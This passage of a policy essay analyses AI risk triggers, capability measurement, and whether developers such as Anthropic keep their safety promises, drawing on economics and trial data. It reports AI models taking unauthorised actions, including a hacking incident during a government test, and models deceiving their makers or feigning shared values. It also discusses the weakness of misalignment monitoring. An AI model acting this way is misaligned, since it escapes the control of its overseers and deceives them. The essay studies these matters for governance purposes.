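| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. But people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chances of success by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, from a moderate hindrance to more than double the chances. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

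The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but fewer than 7 per cent did. With a completion rate that low, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. It would also need to be quicker. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while participants in the original trial were still at work, and its results appeared almost eight months after it began.

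*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a cheaper test than the laboratory trial, in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. A developer using this test as its indicator would have seen a large effect, whereas the laboratory trial showed almost none.

Both results can be right. Making a weapon requires success at every stage, so the chances multiply. If AI raises the chance of completing the planning from 30 to 90 per cent, but the chance of completing the physical work stays at 1 per cent, the overall chance triples from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent but is still small. Whether that increase should activate a trigger depends on how many people would try, which neither test can measure.

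Karnofsky recommends designing easy tests around a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes the limit eval, no remaining practical test could show that it is safe, and the developer should assume a strong possibility that it is dangerous. The laboratory trial came close to being a limit eval, but produced neither a pass nor a fail.

Developers who act once they can no longer rule out the danger accept some false alarms. According to Anthropic, a company that adopts safeguards because it is unsure about the danger also has a weak case for asking its competitors or a government to do the same. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a trigger would persuade others that the danger was real, but this mostly didn't happen.

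### Measuring fast-moving models

The same difficulty arises outside biology. METR's November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software task AI can complete half the time had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Longer tasks make measurement harder because testers need skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes, and a single attempt at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the people METR compares them with.

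Tests also become less useful as models master them. Anterola and colleagues looked for a hacking test that models had not already mastered, that other researchers had checked and that resembled real attacks. The best models already scored about 93 per cent on one well-known candidate. Only the 32-step attack came close to meeting all three requirements, but nobody outside the AI Security Institute had yet replicated it.

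It can also be unclear whether a trigger based on the pace of AI research has been met. One of Anthropic's triggers is that automation doubles the pace of AI progress. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators with unusual access tried to measure that pace. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If the policy and the assessment measure the same thing, Anthropic may be somewhat short of its trigger or well past it.

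Expert judgement is the usual way to fill such gaps, but METR's assessment shows its drawbacks. Even people who saw all the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so the public has to take the conclusion largely on trust. Experts can also be wrong. Before the laboratory trial, a panel of specialists and practised forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. Both figures were too high, and the trial did not show the large difference between the groups that the panel had expected.

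Planners can also watch several indicators, but the result depends on how they combine them. Suppose two tests each catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and raise false alarms for 10 per cent of harmless ones. If either test can trigger the response, the pair catches 96 per cent of dangerous models but raises false alarms for 19 per cent of harmless ones. If both must agree, the figures fall to 64 per cent and 1 per cent. With the costs in the earlier example of a possibly dangerous model, acting on either test is worth about 4 units more than using a single test, before paying for the second test, and requiring both to agree is worth about 4 units less. These figures assume that the tests make independent mistakes, which two sets of written questions about biology probably don't.

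Separate indicators can also measure different aspects of a danger. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks, but its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. A trigger based only on finding flaws might have missed that lead.

### The unemployment thresholds of 2012 to 2014

Central banks have tried publishing a trigger tied to an indicator with decades of good data. After the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England wanted to reassure borrowers that interest rates would stay low. Each promised not to consider raising its rate until unemployment fell to a stated level, provided inflation stayed under control.

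| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2012 | August 2013 |
| Unemployment at the time | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| When the bank expected to reach it | 2015 | 2016 |
| When the bank replaced it | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| When unemployment fell below it | April 2014 | Three months to February 2014 |
| First rate rise | December 2015 | November 2017 |
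| Unemployment at the first rise | 5.0% | 4.3% |

Unemployment fell much faster than either bank had forecast, but the fall did not come with the upward pressure on prices that it was supposed to signal. In the United States, unemployment fell partly because some people had stopped looking for work. In Britain, firms hired many more workers while output per worker stagnated. Wages grew slowly in both countries.

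Neither bank broke its word, because both had said they would not automatically raise rates at the threshold. That caution was wise, since by the banks' own later judgement an automatic rule would have raised American rates about a year and a half too early and British rates more than three years too early. But the guidance that replaced the thresholds was vaguer, so borrowers could no longer check for themselves whether the condition had been met. The Federal Reserve would look at a wide range of information, and the Bank of England would estimate the economy's spare capacity, which nobody can observe directly.

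Anthropic's plan for job losses also uses the unemployment rate, but responds to a rise, extending benefits for longer when the rate reaches about 10 per cent. If displaced workers give up looking for jobs, the rate will understate the damage, just as it overstated the recovery in 2014.

### Leaving enough lead time

A trigger that tracks the danger perfectly is still useless if it goes off too late. The Thames planners subtract the expected rise in the water from the level at which a defence must be ready. When a capability grows by a constant multiple, planners have to divide instead:

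trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every 3.6 months and the response takes nine months to prepare, capability will double 2.5 times before the response is ready. The trigger must therefore be set about 5.7 times below the danger level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours. The trigger would then be tasks that take about 28 hours, just above what public models had reached in November 2026.

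The wait between tests adds to the lead time. If a developer tests its models every six months, a model could pass the trigger the day after a test, and the response would be ready fifteen months later. The trigger would then have to be set at about nine hours, one-eighteenth of the danger level.

This buffer is only right if the pace stays the same. The table shows how much warning a 28-hour trigger gives if it changes.

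| Doubling time | Warning before 160 hours | Compared with the nine months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months too late |
| 3.6 months | 9 months | On time |
| 7.2 months | 18 months | 9 months too early |

The first row is a serious possibility if AI speeds up AI research, as METR's assessment suggests it already has. The last row shows the drawback of a safety buffer. Developers and their customers would bear the burden of the response for nine months longer than necessary, or permanently if progress stopped short of the danger. Planners can reduce this burden by splitting the response. Hiring staff and designing safeguards can begin at the early trigger, and restrictions can wait for a later one, as long as somebody can impose them quickly.

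Errors in the indicator call for a larger buffer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were off by as much as people differ from one another. An error of that size equals about four months of progress at the current pace. To guard against it, the developer in the example would have to lower its trigger from 28 hours to 12, a level that public models would have passed around July 2026.

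The formula also assumes that each doubling is an equal step towards the danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between two minutes and half an hour are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling adds about the same difficulty, which makes the formula more reasonable for today's models than for those of a few years ago. The formula makes no sense for many other benchmarks. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that a test may show which of two models is better without showing how many times better it is.

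The simulated network attack is such a test. Full attacks went from none in ten to six in ten between February and April 2026, and nobody can set a trigger 5.7 times below a first success. The average number of steps gave an earlier signal, but a trigger at 11 steps, which Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025, would have come only five months before Mythos Preview, and nobody knew then that 11 was the right number.

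Computing power gives the longest warning, since a regulator could begin preparing before training starts instead of waiting for test results. But it is the crudest of these indicators, as the EU's threshold shows, and is better for deciding which models to test than which to restrict.

### Agreeing on where the danger begins

Some responses only work if several companies or countries act together. Mengesha and colleagues point out that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether somebody has crossed it, can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this happens.

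Four hundred students played in groups of ten. Each student had ten chips that cost 10 cents each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group 5 cents. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15 in a "catastrophe". The students could propose a target and make pledges before they decided, but neither was binding.

With the threshold fixed at 150, each student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6 and saved €15. A student who expected the others to pay had good reason to pay too, since one missing chip could cost everyone €15. Most groups avoided the catastrophe, even when the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20.

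In another version, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, and nobody learned which until the end. One more €1 chip then lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The lower risk was worth 15 cents to the student who contributed the chip, and the ordinary return brought that to 20 cents. The chip was worth €2 to the whole group, so the group would have done best to contribute everything, but each student did better by letting the others contribute. Cooperation collapsed, and catastrophe became almost certain.

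Barrett and Dannenberg then asked how much of the uncertainty would have to go, in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of w chips, a €1 chip is worth contributing for selfish reasons when

0.05 + 15/w > 1

This holds only if w is below about 16, so a range from 145 to 155 is narrow enough but one from 140 to 160 is too wide. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrower than this limit, and almost never did when it was wider.

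For AI this is discouraging, because better tests may do nothing for cooperation until they are very good. In the experiment, uncertainty had to shrink to about 5 per cent either way before cooperation improved, while estimates of the length of task that AI can complete may be wrong by a factor of two. Cooperation should be easier for the leading AI companies than for the students, who played only once and for small sums, because the companies are few, know each other and can watch each other's releases. But a single developer could release a dangerous model whatever the others did, whereas the students' contributions were added together, so one player who gave little did limited damage.

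The experiment also suggests a solution. If an authority fined every member €15 whenever the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, the students would in effect be playing the first game again, even without knowing the real threshold. A law can do the same for AI by setting a penalty for crossing a line that everyone can see. The line has to be clear but doesn't have to be in exactly the right place, and a clear line will be wrong for some models.

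Anterola and colleagues propose such a trigger for hacking. Any model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the full 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met this trigger in April. The rule has to fix the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used in the test, because models do better with more tokens and a company could otherwise pass by allowing too few.

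The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from setting off the trigger. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success always meets this requirement. Whether a model sets off the trigger therefore depends partly on luck. In ten attempts, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of setting it off, and one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance. More attempts would make weaker models more likely to set it off, but would cost more.

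No authority can enforce this line yet. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a standard common to all developers. For biology, Anterola and colleagues could not find a defensible number, because the tests mostly cover the knowledge required and rarely the physical work.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar wording for their lower trigger in biology. But when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it found its own version too loosely worded to be confident whether the model had met it. Many existing models already met its higher trigger, for new kinds of weapon, if that trigger was read literally. Anthropic concluded that the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and that it would probably change the wording.

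## Will the response be carried out?

In May 2026 Anthropic reworded the trigger that many models had already met if it was read literally. Such a change can correct a mistake or lower a standard, and outsiders often can't tell which. The difference matters because, in the earlier example of a possibly dangerous model, the plan was worth adopting only if the government acted on more than about 81 per cent of its alarms.

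Plans can fail through muddle or lack of money, but also through time inconsistency, when the planner no longer prefers the plan once the time comes to carry it out. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government would like nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't protect any houses there. But people can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting them flood. They build, and the government pays for the dams. Everyone has acted rationally, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

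The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a government announces that it will shut down any model that lacks certain safeguards, which would cost the developer 10 units to install. The developer skips them and signs up hospitals and banks as customers. A shutdown would now cost the country 60 units, while the expected harm from leaving the model running is 40, so the government lets it keep running. A developer that foresees this won't install the safeguards. If the government had been unable to back down, the developer would have installed them for 10 units and no shutdown would have been needed.

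### Binding oneself and keeping room for surprises

An unbreakable promise would ensure that the response is carried out, but it would also bind the planner if the facts turned out differently than expected, as they did for the Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold.

Susanne Lohmann studied this trade-off in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than the government does, but it can still overrule the banker at some loss to itself. In normal times, this loss is large enough to deter the government. In extreme conditions, overruling would be worth the loss, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

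Suppose an AI developer has promised to pause whenever its safeguards lag behind its models. Continuing instead would cause 30 units of expected harm, of which the developer would bear only 5. A pause normally means a loss of 10 units, but in one case in twenty there is an emergency, such as a reckless rival about to take the lead, and the loss would be 100.

| Penalty for breaking the promise | What the developer does | Average cost to society |
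|---|---|---|
| None | Never pauses | 30 |
| 20 | Pauses except in an emergency | 12 |
| Unlimited | Always pauses | 14.5 |

The middle row counts the penalty as a loss. Any penalty between 5 and 95 would produce the same behaviour, so nobody has to choose it precisely, but a penalty below 5 achieves nothing.

A developer can claim an emergency that outsiders have no way to check. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos analysed a similar problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), in which a person is tempted to overspend but will also learn things about their own needs that nobody else can see. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and under certain conditions it needs nothing else, so the person is free to choose anything above the minimum. The equivalent for a developer would be a minimum set of safeguards that it could not reduce for any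 reason, with freedom to decide what to add.

### Revision or broken promise?

A planner who departs from a plan will usually say that circumstances have changed. One way to judge this claim is to ask whether the people who wrote the plan would have accepted that reason at the time.

Suppose the school's caretaker doesn't order oil when the tank is down to 400 litres because the village is about to connect the school to a shared heating system. The people who set the trigger would have agreed, since the new fact removes the rule's purpose. If she doesn't order because oil is expensive this month, they would not have agreed, since they knew oil costs money when they told her to buy it.

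The test is for whether somebody broke a promise, not whether breaking it was wise. It also requires some record of what the people who made the promise expected. For example, the developer's promise to pause is easier to judge if the developer wrote down at the start that losing customers would not count as a reason to carry on.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate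 safeguards.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. On the recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay development and release if necessary, but only in two situations, and only for "highly capable" models, which can roughly double the pace of AI progress:

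- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The first situation may be rare. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The second depends on knowing a lot about rivals' unpublished work. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

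Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July. In version 3.1, it made explicit that it may also pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when nothing requires a pause. This describes an intention but sets no trigger. Anthropic also revised its definition of doubled AI progress in April and again in July, which shows how hard it is to define the condition on which the remaining promise depends.

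### The arguments for and against the change

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. Suppose a careful developer adds 2 units of risk and two careless ones add 10 each, for a total of 22. If the careful one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 20. But if its customers and engineers move to the others, raising the risk from each to 12, the total rises to 24. So the argument depends on how much rivals gain, and how much safety research the world loses, when one company stops.

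The company gave other reasons when it published the new version. Test results had been more ambiguous than it expected, and governments had done less. Anthropic also cited a RAND finding that the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

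GovAI adds that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a very expensive response. GovAI's analysts thought that if the company had left its written promise in place, it could have paused and fallen behind, or invoked an exception for competition and argued that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, and they preferred that the company drop the promise openly.

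They still worried that a company would attract less attention for releasing a model after publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable than for breaking a promise to pause, and they thought a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Anthropic has also changed its default from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, to weaker ones, which it strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

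The critics' best argument is that other people had relied on the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their evidence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues that Anthropic used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. He adds that a commitment is useful only if people can count on it when conditions are unfavourable. If he is right, the damage extends to any future agreement that requires one developer to trust another.

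Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for making the promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agrees. Thomas considers the new policy better, because nobody could sensibly set precise thresholds years in advance, but accepts that the company and its staff made the early commitments sound much firmer than they were.

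Thomas also recalls that by January 2025 staff could read early discussion of something like the new approach. Four months later, Anthropic was still describing its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models. A company may reasonably discuss a change before deciding on it, but outsiders who relied on that description didn't know the change was under discussion.

### Would the authors have accepted these reasons?

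The ambiguous test results fairly easily qualify as a reason to revise the commitment, because Anthropic had expected clearer answers and would probably have agreed to rewrite triggers that didn't work. But they are a reason to change how the company decides that a model is dangerous, not a reason to carry on when it knows its safeguards are inadequate.

A planned response may not be carried out if it depends on safeguards that are too difficult to put in place. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that one company alone would probably be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, and it hoped governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. Its 2023 policy allowed for the possibility that this help would not come, since it committed Anthropic to pause if it could not comply.

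Competition is harder to judge because the 2023 and 2024 versions of the policy treated it differently. As GovAI recounts, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition would not have qualified. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The people who wrote that version might well have accepted the 2026 argument, except that Anthropic said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

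So the change to the triggers looks like a justified revision, while the end of the promise to pause looks more like a response to a foreseen drawback, which may only have been expected and not yet felt. Anthropic did announce that it was ending the promise before any model required a pause, which gave others time to adjust.

### Pauses that no policy required

Anthropic has paused more since dropping the promise than it is known to have done before. In the summer of 2026, it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of these incidents involved Claude Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model's training from November to January, described earlier,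 did not follow a particular incident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that during that delay, the company began moving more than 100 further employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

These pauses count against the most cynical reading of the February change. Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost, and people may disagree about whether six weeks meets that condition. Investors didn't seem to mind. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, though other news may also have moved the price.

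But nobody could have planned around these pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found an organisation for AI standards, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. Amodei wrote in November that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He didn't say what evidence would change his mind.

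### What makes a promise hold

Several devices can raise the probability that a company or government follows through.

| Device | What it binds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every company it covers, on pain of a penalty | The penalty is too small, or the company writes its own standard |
| Outside auditors and embedded evaluators | What a company can credibly claim | They can object but can't stop a release |
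| Public reporting | The company's reputation | The company chooses its goals and what to publish |
| Promise conditional on rivals | The company, once its rivals do the same | Nobody can verify the condition |
| Escape clause | The company, outside the stated exceptions | The exceptions are too wide, or one careless rival frees everyone |

A statute is the strongest of these in principle. California's SB 53 lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, so such a fine resembles the penalty below 5 in the example above. The company can also amend its framework as long as it publishes its reasons. Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the penalties may not apply to promises it makes only in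 its Responsible Scaling Policy.

**Public reporting.** *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reputation enforces a promise. From 2023, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. The study used a detailed scoring guide based on these commitments to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

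A company with a zero may still have protected its weights, since some security measures work better when they aren't disclosed. But the public can't enforce a promise if it can't see whether the company is keeping it. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form others can verify.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals introduced in February, goes some way towards this. One goal was to build a system for attacking its own safeguards that would find at least as many weaknesses as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic itself set the goal, chose the measure and judged the result. The goals are explicitly non-binding, so only its reputation holds the company to them.

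Outside auditors can correct for some of this. Early in 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. In May METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

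Anthropic's next report, published in August, was a harder test. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* outlines the three dangers that it covers. METR examined the section on misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from them was low as of July. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

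METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and these examples led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report would have trusted the monitoring too much, which is a good argument for giving auditors private access.

The review also shows the limits of auditing. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough, that reassurance won't hold as models improve. METR published almost three months after the date Anthropic's claim covered, and at the pace described earlier, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown by more than half in that time. Anthropic's policy also doesn't commit it to any particular response to an unfavourable review.

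Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay because they work inside the company. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". However, Anthropic chose to invite them, and no law yet stops it from withdrawing the invitation.

**Promises that depend on rivals.** A company that fears falling behind can promise to pause if its competitors do. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gains nothing and the other gains 4. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if each binds itself to pause if and only if the other does, they can only pause together or race together, and both will pause because each gains more that way.

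A commitment to pause if others do only works if each company can see what the others are doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June Anthropic wanted several leading companies to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it. Without such an agreement, every company can sincerely say it is waiting for the others.

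A company can write escape clauses into its policy in advance, as Anthropic did in 2023 and 2024. METR's early guidance on such policies allowed an exception when cautious companies might fall behind reckless ones, as long as any company that used it said so openly. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

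OpenAI's clause applies only after something has happened that outsiders can see. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply when a rival was "on track" to pass a threshold, which left more to the company's own forecast. Even a well-written clause weakens the promise, because a single rival can trigger it. If each of five rivals independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a poorly protected model in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 41 per cent. Once a second company has relaxed its safeguards in response, a third can cite both as grounds for relaxing its own.

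### Getting used to danger

A plan can also lapse gradually, without anyone deciding to break it. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without clear thresholds, Anthropic's new policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm. If people tolerate 20 per cent more risk with each new model, they will tolerate about six times the original risk after ten models.

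A company can also move a clear threshold when its models get close to it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" for further testing, saying that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards.

Something similar happened with AI research. Under its 2025 policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one just as the lower one was becoming relevant, two weeks after the company reported that it was getting hard to rule out this ability. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic removed the threshold to avoid crossing it, since staff had been discussing the new approach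 for a year, and the company still reports on the risk of sabotage.

One proposed defence is the *retroactive if-then commitment*, in which people ask what commitment they would have written a few years ago and act as if they had written it. Someone in 2020 might have said that developers should stop if an AI system appeared to deceive its makers or pretended to share their values. Models have since done these things, or come close. On this argument, developers should pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and the developers have put them in place. They should do so even if it's unclear whether a model has passed the imagined threshold, because the time to stop is when a system looks potentially dangerous.

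The argument shows how easily people redefine what alarms them. Its weakness is hindsight. Someone who now imagines what people would have promised in 2020 can easily pick the five alarming events that came true and forget the other ninety-five they might have listed. People in 2020 could also have been wrong about what would justify a halt. Some might have demanded one once a machine could pass for a human in conversation, but few would now say that this alone was enough. By the test used above, the people who demanded a halt might have accepted several years of experience with such machines as a reason to revise the rule.

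Studying real written promises avoids the first problem. A reviewer could list every threshold in the companies' 2023 and 2024 frameworks, including those no model has reached, and record which ones models have since met, how the company responded, and why it changed any of the thresholds.

A company could also agree that any change weakening a trigger or a response takes effect only after six months. It could still correct mistakes, but would find it harder to rewrite a rule to suit a model it was about to release. With this delay, the 2025 threshold for AI research would have stayed in force until August 2026. Someone outside the company would have to decide which changes count as weakening, since Anthropic described even its May 2025 narrowing of its security standard as minor.

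## What should happen until the evidence arrives?

If nobody can count on the response, the default matters more, because it is what happens when nobody acts. AI development can *continue by default*, with developers building and releasing models until evidence of danger meets a trigger, or *stop by default*, with developers holding back until evidence of safety meets a condition. American law uses both approaches. A new medicine can't go on sale until regulators approve it, but a dietary supplement can stay on sale until regulators show that it is unsafe.

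Most of the plans described so far let development continue by default. The default matters while tests are running, and it still matters afterwards if the results are unclear or nobody acts on them. Suppose a regulator tests ten new models and finds one plainly dangerous and three plainly safe, with unclear results for the other six. Nine models go ahead if development continues by default, but only three if it stops by default. If the regulator is too short of staff to read the results, all ten go ahead under the first default and none under the second.

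Test results have often been unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards once they could no longer rule out a danger. This reverses the default for those safeguards, because a model gets them unless tests show that it doesn't need them. But the companies usually still release the model, and each decides for itself how much doubt is enough to require safeguards.

### The earlier example in reverse

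The earlier example had a 20 per cent chance of 200 units of harm, a restriction that costs 20, and monitoring that costs 2, with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Now suppose the government restricts the model at once and lifts the restriction if monitoring detects no danger. Lifting it saves only 10 of the 20 units, because customers have already gone without the model for half the period. If the model is dangerous after all, lifting the restriction leads to the full 200 units of harm.

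The chance that the model is dangerous and gets the all-clear is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The chance that it is harmless and gets the all-clear is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If k is now the probability that the government acts on an all-clear, the expected cost is

2 + 20 + k[0.04 × (200 − 10) − 0.72 × 10] = 22 + 0.4k

The plan that continues by default costs 42 − 27.2k, where k is the probability that the government acts on an alarm.

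| Follow-through (k) | Continue by default | Stop by default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 22.4 |
| 0.8 | 20.2 | 22.3 |
| 0.5 | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| 0 | 42 | 22 |

If the government is equally likely to follow through under both plans, continuing by default is better only when that likelihood, k, exceeds about 0.72. A government should therefore let development continue if it reliably acts on its alarms, and otherwise stop it first. Follow-through may also differ between the plans, because a company with a model to sell will resist a new restriction but press officials to lift an existing one.

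Acting on the all-clear makes the government slightly worse off. After an all-clear, the chance of danger is still 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 5.3 per cent, so lifting the restriction saves 10 units but adds an expected loss of about 10.5. The government would do better to keep the restriction without monitoring, at a total cost of 20. To justify its cost, the monitoring would therefore have to be strict enough to catch more than 86 per cent of dangerous models. Alternatively, the government could require two independent all-clears. Even if the second test also cost 2, this would cut the remaining chance of danger to 1.2 per cent and the total cost to about 19.

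People who disagree about the danger may find it harder to agree on a default than on a conditional plan. The two people who put the danger at 5 and 25 per cent agreed on a plan that continues development by default only because follow-through was certain. If they expect the government to act on only half of its signals, the first person should still want development to continue by default (a cost of 9.4, compared with 18.7 for stopping), but the second should want it to stop (23.4, compared with 34.8 for continuing).

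### A prohibition with conditions for lifting it

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is a prominent proposal to stop by default. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Daron Acemoglu, whose model with Lensman favours cautious adoption of AI, has also signed.

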